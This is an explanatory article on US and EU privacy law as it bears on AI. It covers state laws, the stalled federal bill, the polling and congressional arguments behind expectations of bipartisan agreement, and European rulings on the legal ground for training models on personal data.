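# Privacy Rules for AI: The Expected Bipartisan Consensus and What the Rules Would Require

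## How privacy law works and where AI systems use personal data

Data privacy law governs when companies and other organisations may collect information about people, what they may use it for, and what they must do when someone asks to see it or wants it deleted. AI developers depend on large amounts of this information. They train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on trillions of words, many of them written by or about identifiable people, and users then enter private questions into the finished product. Since 2022, American lawmakers of both parties have called a national privacy law the first step in regulating AI, and many observers expected one to pass early with little dispute. But as of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, meaning one that covers personal data across most businesses rather than in a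 single sector such as health.

AI companies face privacy rules from older federal statutes, a growing set of state laws and, if they serve Europeans, the European Union. These rules share a small set of terms.

### The basic terms

Personal data is information linked, or reasonably linkable, to an identifiable person. Nearly all the state laws use some version of this wording (Francis, 2025, *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*), and it closely resembles the European definition. A forum post under a nickname, for example, is still personal data if a company could reasonably work out who wrote it. A company can take data outside the definition by deidentifying it, but in most states it must then take reasonable measures to prevent the data from being traced back to a person, publicly commit not to try to trace it, and bind anyone who receives the data to the same terms. Replacing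 names with codes and keeping the key in a separate place only makes the data "pseudonymous", and most of the law still applies.

Some kinds of personal data get stronger protection as sensitive data. The lists differ from state to state, but Francis finds that they commonly include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health conditions, sexual orientation, immigration status, genetic and biometric data, data from a known child, and location data precise to within 1,750 feet. The European list adds political opinions and trade union membership and leaves out location. In most states a company needs a person's agreement, called opt-in consent, before it uses their sensitive data. For other data the usual approach is notice and consent, which lets a company use data as its privacy policy describes if it has told people or they have agreed. The law professor Daniel Solove observes in *Understanding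 the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) that this leaves companies significant freedom to decide what data to collect and why.

Privacy laws divide duties between two roles. A controller is the company that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data for the controller, under its instructions, and has fewer duties. An AI company can hold both roles at once. If a clinic rents an AI company's chatbot to answer patients' questions, the clinic is the controller and the AI company is its processor. If the AI company also keeps the conversations to train its next model, it would probably count as a controller for that use, because it chose the purpose itself.

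Individuals can ask a controller for access to the data it holds about them, correction of mistakes, deletion, and portability, meaning a copy they can take to another service. Solove finds these rights in nearly all the state laws, though Iowa's has no right of correction. European law also gives people a broad right to object when a company uses their data without consent because it has a legitimate interest in doing so. The person must object on grounds particular to her situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Most American states offer a narrower right to opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of data, and profiling that feeds into important decisions, such as those about housing, credit or insurance, and these uses do not include training an AI model.

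### The laws in force

Congress has regulated privacy sector by sector. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs firms that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers financial institutions, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects data from a child under 13. Most of these statutes apply based on the kind of company that holds the information, so a diagnosis that federal law protects strictly in a hospital's files has almost no federal protection on a web forum. House Republicans introduced a general privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026, but Congress has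 not enacted it. The bill would leave the sector statutes in place, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer of consumer privacy, covers the gaps between the sector statutes. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, so a company could violate Section 5 by training on customers' messages after promising not to. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Section 5 applies to almost any commercial AI developer, but it does not list privacy duties or give consumers a right to access or delete their data. A company that makes few privacy promises also faces less risk of a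 deception claim.

States have filled part of the gap with comprehensive privacy laws. Nineteen states passed one between 2018 and 2024, beginning with California. None did in 2025, but Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont followed in 2026. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told a House hearing on 3 June that 21 of the 22 such laws had the "same core structure", according to LaCasse's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. Vermont became the 23rd state on 16 June, according to LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*. Another trade group, CCIA (2026), still counted four new laws for the year in mid-November. Massachusetts may soon add another. Both chambers of its legislature have passed versions of a bill, but ACLU of Massachusetts' *Lawmakers should finish what they started* describes a final text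 still under negotiation.

The law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24 states, one more than Francis, probably because it includes Florida. Francis leaves Florida out because most of the state's law applies only to companies that have more than $1 billion in annual revenue and also depend on online advertising, run a large app store or make smart speakers.

The shared structure comes from the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that never became law. Virginia adopted its framework in 2021, and the other states followed with variations. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) classifies all four of the newest laws as largely Virginia-style, which brings the number of Virginia-style laws to 22 of 23. In these states, only the attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. California, the exception, has a dedicated privacy agency, covers employee data, and lets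 people sue after certain data breaches. However, it has looser rules on sensitive data than the other states. Companies do not need prior consent for most uses, and residents who want to limit those uses must tell the business.

Comprehensive state privacy laws typically bind only companies that process the data of a minimum number of residents, often 100,000 a year. A large AI developer easily meets that threshold, but a small firm that collects web pages and resells them may not. The newest laws are not yet in force. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on 1 January 2027, Alabama's on 1 May 2027 and Vermont's on 1 January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). For now, residents of 31 states, including Florida, have no comprehensive privacy law in force.

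In the European Union, one law sets most of the privacy rules. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since 2018 to companies established in the EU and to foreign companies that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Unlike the American laws, it prohibits a controller from processing personal data unless it has one of six legal grounds. These include consent, the performance of a contract, and legitimate interests, which the controller must weigh against the interests of the person concerned. Francis notes that the state laws borrowed many of the GDPR's terms but not this requirement. National regulators enforce the GDPR and can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

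On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on a package of amendments that may change the GDPR. Their position would keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and add an article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position only in February 2027, so the current text will apply until well after that.

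### Five points of contact

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis writes about her illness on a public patients' forum, under her own name. A company that builds language models copies the page, along with billions of others, to train a model. Two years later she asks the company's chatbot about a new symptom and mentions her diagnosis. Then a stranger types her name into the same chatbot and asks about her. By then her information has been in the training data, a stored conversation, an output and perhaps the model's weights, and the model may also have inferred things about her that she never wrote down. Different rules could apply at each point, and they depend heavily on where she lives.

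*Training data.* Developers gather most of their text by scraping, the automated copying of web pages, and add licensed material and often their own users' conversations. HIPAA does not protect the woman here, since neither the forum nor the developer is her doctor. A state privacy law might, but most of these laws exclude publicly available information, partly to avoid conflicting with the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee. The exclusion typically covers anything that a company reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public, and a signed post on an open forum seems to fit. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a forum open only to registered members. Connecticut revised its rules on public information with effect from October 2026, so the boundary is still changing. Connecticut also requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data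 to train large language models, as PYMNTS reported, and Vermont will require the same, but disclosure does not let her stop the training.

The GDPR has no general exception for public information, so an AI developer would need a legal ground to copy a web page that a patient in Lyon wrote about her health. The GDPR also bans processing health data, with an exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public". Lawyers could argue over whether a page written for fellow patients meets that exception.

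*The weights.* During training, software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of the text. Afterwards the model runs without the text, and nobody can open the file of weights and read her post in it. But models can reproduce some passages of their training data, which researchers call memorisation. If this model can connect her name with her diagnosis, the weights themselves arguably hold information linkable to her. A deletion request could apply to the model if the weights are personal data, but otherwise it would cover only the company's stored copy of the forum page.

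*Prompts and stored conversations.* The chatbot sends her question about the new symptom to the company's servers, which may store it for months with her account details. Privacy law applies more clearly here because she has not made the conversation public, the company is plainly a controller, and most comprehensive state laws treat a health condition as sensitive data and require her opt-in consent. Washington State has no comprehensive law but has a separate statute on consumer health data. HIPAA would apply if her hospital had supplied the chatbot, but it generally does not cover one she signed up for herself. The FTC could act if the company broke its own privacy policy.

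Companies do not always need consent, however. State laws generally let a company process data to provide a service that a customer has specifically requested, which would cover answering her question. They also let a company use data for internal research to develop or improve its products. Developers have a large financial stake in whether training their next models would fit that exception. Francis points out that the laws try to confine such exceptions to what is necessary for the stated purpose.

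*Outputs.* The chatbot may answer the stranger's question from the model's weights, or it may search the web, find the forum page and summarise it. The answer may be accurate, or it may be wrong or confuse her with someone who shares her name. Rights of correction and deletion are hard to apply here because legislators wrote them for records that a company holds, while a chatbot composes its answer on request and may word it differently a minute later. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which gives a European an additional legal argument. In the United States, the public-information exclusion could come up again when the answer repeats something she published. If the answer is false and damaging, she might turn to defamation law.

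*Conclusions about a person.* If the stranger is a landlord who asks whether she would be a reliable tenant, the model might reply, based on the forum post, that her illness may affect her income and that she could fall behind on the rent, though she wrote neither of these things. State laws have begun to address such conclusions. From January 2027, Delaware's definition of sensitive data will include inferences used to reveal sensitive characteristics, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*. A few states let people question the result of automated profiling and have the decision reconsidered if the data was wrong. Colorado's amended AI law, also due in January 2027, will require notice to the person, and in some cases human review, when automated technology materially influences a decision about housing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act might apply if the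 AI company were in the business of supplying reports on tenants. Most state privacy laws would not cover a landlord with a few flats, who would be far below their size thresholds.

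## The case for expecting early bipartisan agreement

On 18 October 2023 a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and personal data. The House had been without a speaker for 16 days and could not pass bills, but members of both parties used the hearing to argue that Congress should enact a national privacy law before it wrote other rules for AI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported a "clear, bipartisan consensus" on the point. It was a short step from there to predicting that privacy would be the part of AI policy on which the parties agreed early. That prediction rests on five claims:

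1. Large majorities of Republicans and Democrats want limits on what companies do with their data.
2. Leaders of both parties have called privacy the first step in regulating AI.
3. Republican and Democratic states have passed similar privacy laws, so Congress has a template.
4. The harm is familiar, and lawmakers can act against it without agreeing on how powerful AI will become.
5. Businesses want a single national rule.

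All five were broadly true in 2023 and still are, but each leaves something out. Those omissions explain much of why Congress has not passed the law.

### Public opinion

Most Americans expect AI to harm their privacy. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 71 per cent thought the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3 per cent thought it would make it more secure. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helps or hurts in six areas, including jobs and the economy. Privacy had the worst result, with 63 per cent answering "hurts" and 13 per cent "helps".

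Support for privacy also holds up when people must weigh it against something else they value. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of respondents preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult citizens, 62 per cent thought technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' data than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, while 20 per cent thought the reverse.

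Three other polls from 2026 asked more directly about government action and broke the answers down by party. The Program for Public Consultation's *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026), run by University of Maryland researchers, covered AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as decisions on loans, hiring and insurance claims. In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters to weigh innovation against protecting the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) records whether people thought the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The table compares their results with Gallup's.

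| Poll | Respondents | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Program for Public Consultation | About 2,000 adults, February 2026 | Require new AI programs that make important decisions to pass a government-designed test | 82% | 78% |
| Fox News | Registered voters, May 2026 | Put protecting the public ahead of innovation | 83% | 77% |
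| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |

None of these questions was about a privacy law. Gallup combined data security with AI safety and did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. The Maryland researchers listed data privacy as one purpose of the test, along with following regulations and avoiding bias, so a respondent could favour the test without caring much about privacy. They also drew their sample from opt-in online panels. An earlier Pew survey, from 2023, came closer. According to CDP Institute's *Survey on privacy by age, race & politics*, people on both sides said they would support more legislation on how companies use consumer data. But "more legislation" could mean a law that bans the sale of health data or one that requires a longer privacy policy.

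Poll answers can easily be misread as support for a particular bill. In January 2022 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reported in a headline that 56 per cent of 2,000 voters polled wanted a federal privacy law. But the pollsters had asked about a proposal to make it illegal for social media companies to recommend content using personal data, according to the summary in IAPP's *Poll* (2022).

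Bipartisan majorities are also common in polls of this kind. In the same Maryland survey, 79 per cent of Republicans favoured a new federal agency for AI, and 72 per cent favoured an annual tax on fortunes above $50 million. Neither proposal has come close to passing Congress.

The parties' voters differ more on whom they trust to enforce a law. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with a Republican in the White House, Pew Research Center found that the figures were 61 and 74 per cent respectively. A federal privacy law would depend heavily on a federal agency, so some voters who want limits on companies may still distrust the enforcer named in a given bill.

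### What party leaders meant by a first step

The politicians were more specific than the polls. At the October hearing Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the full committee, said that a national privacy standard "must be the first step" towards a safe and prosperous AI future, according to Miller's *Transcript* (2023). Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called privacy legislation the "bedrock of any AI regulation". All five witnesses endorsed the privacy bill that the committee had approved 53 to 2 in 2022. The witnesses included the head of a software trade group, a film actor speaking for his union and the director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

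Senators had said similar things a month earlier. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told a hearing that a comprehensive privacy law should be the "first step", and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said Congress needed to pass one, as Duball and LaCasse report in *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*.

McMorris Rodgers and Pallone seem to have wanted somewhat different laws, though. Pallone wanted data minimisation, a duty to collect and use no more personal data than a set standard allows, and called notice and consent alone "wholly insufficient". McMorris Rodgers spoke of transparency, individual control, data security and flexibility for business. They had bridged the gap once, when they sponsored the 2022 bill together. But by September 2023 the committee was revising that bill to make it friendlier to business, The Record's *Federal privacy legislation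 is the 'foundation for any AI efforts'* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the work. McMorris Rodgers had already warned in March that very strict rules would help plaintiffs' lawyers sue.

Calling privacy the first step also gave Congress a reason to put off AI rules. A week after the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, gathered technology executives to discuss AI, McMorris Rodgers told a privacy conference that Congress should pass a privacy law "before jumping into any AI legislation". She was a sponsor of the privacy bill, and there is little reason to think she wanted delay for its own sake. But Blackburn had been working on a privacy law for a decade without success, so legislators who disliked AI regulation could put it off by agreeing that privacy should come first. Some people disagreed with that order, including Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council,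 a trade group, who told the Senate hearing that a privacy law was "absolutely critical" but did not have to come first.

Two House witnesses who endorsed the 2022 privacy bill also disagreed about whether Congress would need a separate AI law. Amba Kak, AI Now's director, thought that the bill's protections and regulators' existing powers could provide an adequate baseline without one, as IAPP (2023) reported. Kak argued that a wholly new framework would cause delay and give the large companies more influence over the rules. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, expected Congress to need a comprehensive AI law eventually because existing laws were inadequate to deal with the misuse of AI, and saw the privacy bill as preparation for that law.

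The Senate's bipartisan AI working group, led by Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans, published a roadmap in May 2024. The senators supported a strong federal privacy law covering data minimisation, security, consumer rights, consent and data brokers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024). But privacy and legal liability together made up only one of the roadmap's eight areas, and the senators encouraged committees to take up AI issues piece by piece. They hoped to reduce the amount of "non-public" personal information in AI systems, which seems to exclude the public web pages from which developers take much of their training data. They did not say how federal law should affect the states' AI laws. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force on AI recommended that privacy laws be generally applicable and technology-neutral, which supporters of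 almost any privacy bill could accept.

### The state laws as a template

Both Republican and Democratic legislatures have passed privacy laws modeled on Virginia's. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually argues for light regulation of technology, treats this as proof of bipartisan support for a "targeted, balanced approach". It praises the House Republicans' SECURE Data Act for building on the states' work but expects any federal privacy bill to be hard to pass.

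Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, read the similar state laws the opposite way when the House subcommittee took up the bill in June 2026. Fitzgerald's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* presents them as evidence of the technology industry's lobbying power. According to the testimony, technology companies drafted the model behind the failed Washington bill, an industry lobbyist then encouraged a Virginia legislator to introduce a similar bill, and industry-funded groups promoted the resulting law in other states. EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, gave Virginia's law an F in their scorecard.

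EPIC campaigns for stricter rules and has an interest in telling the story this way. But Fitzgerald also quotes Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator from Kentucky who first introduced a stronger bill. In 2024 Westerfield said the state's Chamber of Commerce, informed by some of the largest companies in the country, had demanded that the bill not advance.

Legislators of both parties voted for these laws, and companies helped write them. The lobbying weakens the inference that legislators chose the Virginia model because they preferred it to something stricter. When the House committee considered stricter rules in 2022, it approved them almost unanimously, and Maryland later based its data minimisation standard on that bill. Congress therefore has two templates with bipartisan votes behind them, and they conflict on a central duty. The Virginia model generally lets a company collect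 the data it needs for any purpose it discloses, while Maryland's limits collection to what the company reasonably needs to provide the product or service the customer requested.

Lobbying over the template continues in the states. In May 2026 Vermont legislators received a chart, Lenz's *CT25 Comparative Analysis* (2026), comparing their bill with Connecticut's law, with a red cross beside each provision that departed from a "national consensus" framework. Once people accept that such a consensus exists, a state that wants to go further has to justify doing so.

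### A familiar harm

Opinion about AI itself was sharply divided in 2023. *AI Regulation is Coming*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who saw a "moral panic" about AI, with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some proposals required legislators to take a side. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted companies to obtain licences for high-risk AI development, which makes most sense to someone who thinks AI could be very dangerous.

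Privacy appeared to avoid the dispute. Kak told the House hearing that nobody knew where AI was going but that its existing harms were well known. The privacy-first argument also continued after the debates of 2023. Whittaker (2025) makes it in *Privacy Please! Data Privacy Should Be Tech Priority #1*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, by pointing to targeted advertising, identity theft and foreign adversaries' use of Americans' data, all of which a reader could accept as concerns without any opinion about advanced AI.

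But trade associations and consumer groups had already argued for years over the terms of a privacy law, and AI gave neither side an obvious reason to give up its position.

The harms members described at the hearing were not all privacy harms, either. Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned of criminals who clone a son's voice from a few seconds of audio and call his parents to ask for money. Pallone mentioned deepfakes, biased hiring systems and chatbots that had leaked medical records. Data minimisation might have prevented the leaks by keeping the records out of the chatbots' reach, but it would do much less to stop a criminal from copying a voice from a public video. Members could therefore agree that AI was hurting people and still need several laws to address the harms.

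A privacy law also cannot stay neutral about AI's potential for long, because AI developers need data. *Mapping the AI Policy Landscape Circa 2023*, published early that year by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contends that data collection makes algorithmic systems capable, so heavy-handed privacy rules could limit their benefits. The more someone expects from AI, the more harm they will see in a strict limit on training data. Competition with China adds to the pressure. McMorris Rodgers and Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, argued in October 2023 that a national privacy law would help the United States stay ahead. If privacy rules slowed American developers, the same concern could become a reason to weaken the rules.

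### Business support for a single rule

Businesses have consistently asked for one national law. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce told the September 2023 privacy conference that the Chamber wanted a "single, national" statute, and BSA, the software trade group whose head testified in October, also supported a federal law. The number of states with comprehensive privacy laws has grown from 12 at the time of the conference to 23, which gives companies that operate nationally a stronger reason to want uniform rules.

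Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, sat on the same panel as Crenshaw and also called for a national law. McMorris Rodgers had told the conference that the state laws made businesses spend more on compliance, while Butler objected that many of them were weak or unclear. A weak national law that replaced every state law would remove that added expense but weaken privacy protection in the states with the strongest laws.

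The disputed point is preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, as it did in the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, or it can set a single standard that no state may exceed. Only a single standard gives businesses uniform rules, and advocates will sometimes accept one. Fitzgerald explained that EPIC had supported the bipartisan bills of 2022 and 2024, despite objecting to their preemption clauses, because their rules were mostly stronger than the states'. EPIC opposes the SECURE Data Act because it combines broader preemption with weaker rules, which Fitzgerald considers worse than having no federal law.

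A deal therefore requires businesses to accept stricter rules in return for uniformity, and their support for a single rule does not show how strict a rule they would accept. Legislators have come close to such a bargain. In April 2024 McMorris Rodgers and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a draft bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws but spared some on financial, health and employee data, as SecurityWeek reported. The bill lost support within months, and Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* describes how House Republicans began drafting a new one on their own in 2025.

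Preemption also divides Republicans. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked state AI laws, after 17 Republican governors publicly opposed it, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The provision included no national privacy standard to replace those laws, so the vote is only indirect evidence about a privacy bill. Still, it suggests that many Republicans will defend state law when Congress offers little in return.

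Voters give legislators little guidance on whether Congress should override state AI laws. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,330 people in February and March, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15 per cent preferred the states and 33 per cent were unsure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government, by 57 per cent to 48, although House Republicans wrote the bill with the broadest preemption clause. But a federal lead is compatible with stricter state laws, and the pollsters did not ask whether Congress should override them.

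### Forecasts that differed

Not everyone expected early agreement. R Street called privacy and data collection "perhaps the most important" fault line in AI policy. It noted that more than a decade of calls for privacy legislation had not produced a comprehensive law. It thought targeted measures had a better chance than broad ones in the short term, and that children's safety bills were the most likely both to advance and to face long constitutional challenges. The House has since voted on children's online safety, which is consistent with that forecast.

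Bill Whyman's undated forecast for CSIS was probably written in the few months after July 2023, because it refers to the safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House that month and describes executive orders on AI as still in preparation. Whyman did not expect a broad national AI law within the next few years, and predicted a patchwork of agency actions, with legislation succeeding only on less controversial subjects such as research funding and children's safety. Whyman described privacy as central to AI regulation and noted that the United States had no national privacy law, but did not list one among the likely outcomes.

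Some people close to the negotiations also had doubts. In September 2023, Butler worried that a bill as strong as the 2022 one might not pass. Five days after the October hearing, *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy* (2023), on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, found strong bipartisan interest in AI legislation but no consensus on "either substance or process". That judgement was about AI bills in general, but it fits the privacy bills too.

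The more sceptical forecasts have held up better. Whyman and R Street gave less weight to how many people supported a measure and more to slow procedure, divided control and organised interests in Congress. Congress has passed no comprehensive privacy law or broad AI law since they wrote. It did pass the narrow Take It Down Act in April 2025, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Whyman was less accurate about the states, giving a low probability to a big state such as California passing a major AI law that would reshape American regulation. Colorado, a much smaller state, enacted a broad AI law in May 2024.

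## Permission to train on personal data

The party leaders who called privacy the first step in 2023 mostly left open whether a company needs permission to train a model on what people have already put online. A law can settle this in three ways. It can require a person's consent before a company trains on their data. It can accept legitimate interests, which in European law lets a company use the data without asking if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. Or it can exempt publicly available information, so that a company needs no permission for anything on the open web.

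The choice of rule largely decides who has to act. Under a consent rule, the company must find each person and ask. Under a legitimate interests rule, the company must justify its use of the data in writing, and people can object if they find out about it. Under an exemption, neither has to do anything. Few people know which datasets contain their writing, so a rule that relies on objections will probably protect only a small share of them.

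Canada's federal law requires consent by default. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the outset. Training in the European Union mostly relies on legitimate interests, and training in American states mostly relies on the exemption.

### The European test

The GDPR does not rank its legal grounds, so a developer may choose between consent and legitimate interests. Developers who scrape the web generally choose legitimate interests because they have no practical way to ask for consent. In September 2024 the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in Europe, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, how a developer should prove that this ground applies. The EDPB replied that December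 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out three steps. A developer must pass all three and document its reasoning.

The developer must first identify its interest, which has to be lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Few serious developers would fail this step. Building a chatbot to assist users or a system to detect fraud can qualify. "Developing AI" might be too vague, because the EDPB expects a company to explain what type of model it is building, what the model should be able to do, and whether it plans to sell the model or use it internally.

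Next, the developer must show that it needs the personal data. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose, the developer cannot rely on this ground. The result depends largely on how well the alternative has to work. A developer could replace names with invented ones or leave out whole categories of website, but the model would probably be a little worse at some tasks. The EDPB compares the developer's plan with alternatives that would work "just as effectively", which favours the developer. But in a footnote it also quotes an adviser to the EU's highest court, who thought in 2008 that an alternative needed only to "perform adequately", a test that more developers would fail.

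The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against those of the people in the data. The EDPB tells regulators to consider:

- the kind of data, with financial and location data treated as serious even though they are not on the GDPR's sensitive list;
- the scale of the collection, and whether it includes children;
- what could happen to people afterwards, and how likely it is;
- whether people could reasonably have expected this use.

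The scale of scraping counts against it, because it collects huge amounts of data about huge numbers of people without distinguishing between them. People's expectations are harder to judge, because they depend on the website and its privacy settings, on whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and on whether the person knows the information is online. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not prove that people expected it. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests when the company processed so much of their data.

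A developer that seems to be losing at this point can add safeguards to change the result. It can mask names and email addresses, wait between collecting the data and using it so that people have time to act, or offer an opt-out that, unlike the GDPR's right to object, requires no reasons. A developer that scrapes the web can also skip sites on sensitive subjects, obey robots.txt (the file a website's owner uses to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid), and keep an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts. Only measures beyond what the GDPR already requires count in the developer's favour.

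The EDPB assigns no weights to these factors and tells regulators to decide case by case, so two regulators could apply the test to the same dataset and reach different conclusions.

### Meta in Cologne

A dispute over Meta's AI training brought the test before a court. Meta had planned to train on Europeans' public posts in 2024 but delayed for about a year while it talked to the Irish regulator and added safeguards, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). In April 2025 it announced that training would begin on 27 May. The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, arguing among other things that Meta had not demonstrated a legitimate interest, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*.

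The court refused on 23 May, four days before the start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. In balancing the interests, it gave great weight to Meta's safeguards. Meta used only public posts by adults and removed details such as addresses and licence plate numbers. It had also announced the plan in 2024 and told users how to object before training began. The judges found that Meta's interest prevailed even though the data could still include health information and information about minors. Mondaq, a legal news site, expected this conclusion to attract criticism.

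Legitimate interests alone could not justify using the health information, so the judges also relied on the GDPR's exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public". According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, they reasoned that someone who writes about her own health in a public post or on a public account must know that anyone can read it and that search engines can find it. The exception cannot cover a friend who appears in the post, since the friend published nothing. The judges thought the GDPR's ban on processing health data would apply to the friend's data only once the friend asked for its removal, but they were not entirely sure.

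This ruling is probably the most useful one AI developers have in Europe, but its reach is limited. It was an urgent, preliminary decision that does not bind other courts. The Hamburg privacy regulator remained critical afterwards, although the Irish one had taken a positive view of Meta's plans, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Meta's users also have accounts, so it could notify them and give them a way to object, which most scrapers cannot do. A company that copies a patients' forum has no relationship with the patients, and the EDPB treats that relationship as relevant to what people can expect.

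### OpenAI in Rome

OpenAI is closer to the harder case because it trained on web text written by people who had never dealt with the company. But the one large European fine over its training ended without a ruling on the legal ground for that training.

In December 2024 the Italian regulator, known as the Garante, announced a fine of €15 million against OpenAI, the first under the GDPR for generative AI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante also found that the company had failed to report a data breach, check users' ages or explain clearly what it did with data, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The finding on training did not rule out legitimate interests as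 a legal ground, since in April 2023 the Garante had itself told OpenAI to choose between that and consent. A company must choose its ground before it starts training and be able to defend the choice.

A Rome court annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026. The GDPR gives each company with an establishment in the EU one lead regulator, in the country of that establishment. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator recognised as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante still adopted its decision that November, arguing that a change of lead regulator could not affect violations that were already over. Judge Damiana Colla held that jurisdiction moves to the new lead regulator at any time before a final decision, because otherwise a court would have to examine the violations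 just to determine who could investigate them.

The judge examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so the court did not rule on the training itself. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm says in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the result is still in practice a defeat on the merits for the Italian regulator. The Irish regulator can now take up the questions, but PPC Land notes that it has long been criticised for its pace. The privacy group noyb has complained that Ireland collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines its regulator imposed on large companies, though many of those fines are under appeal.

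### The Digital Omnibus

The pending amendment that would confirm legitimate interests as a ground for AI training began as Article 88c of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission also wanted to relax the ban on using sensitive data for AI, as Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* describes. Contributors to the blog Truth on the Market supported both changes, according to its post *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). White reports that Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, thought the original proposals would create more issues than they simplified.

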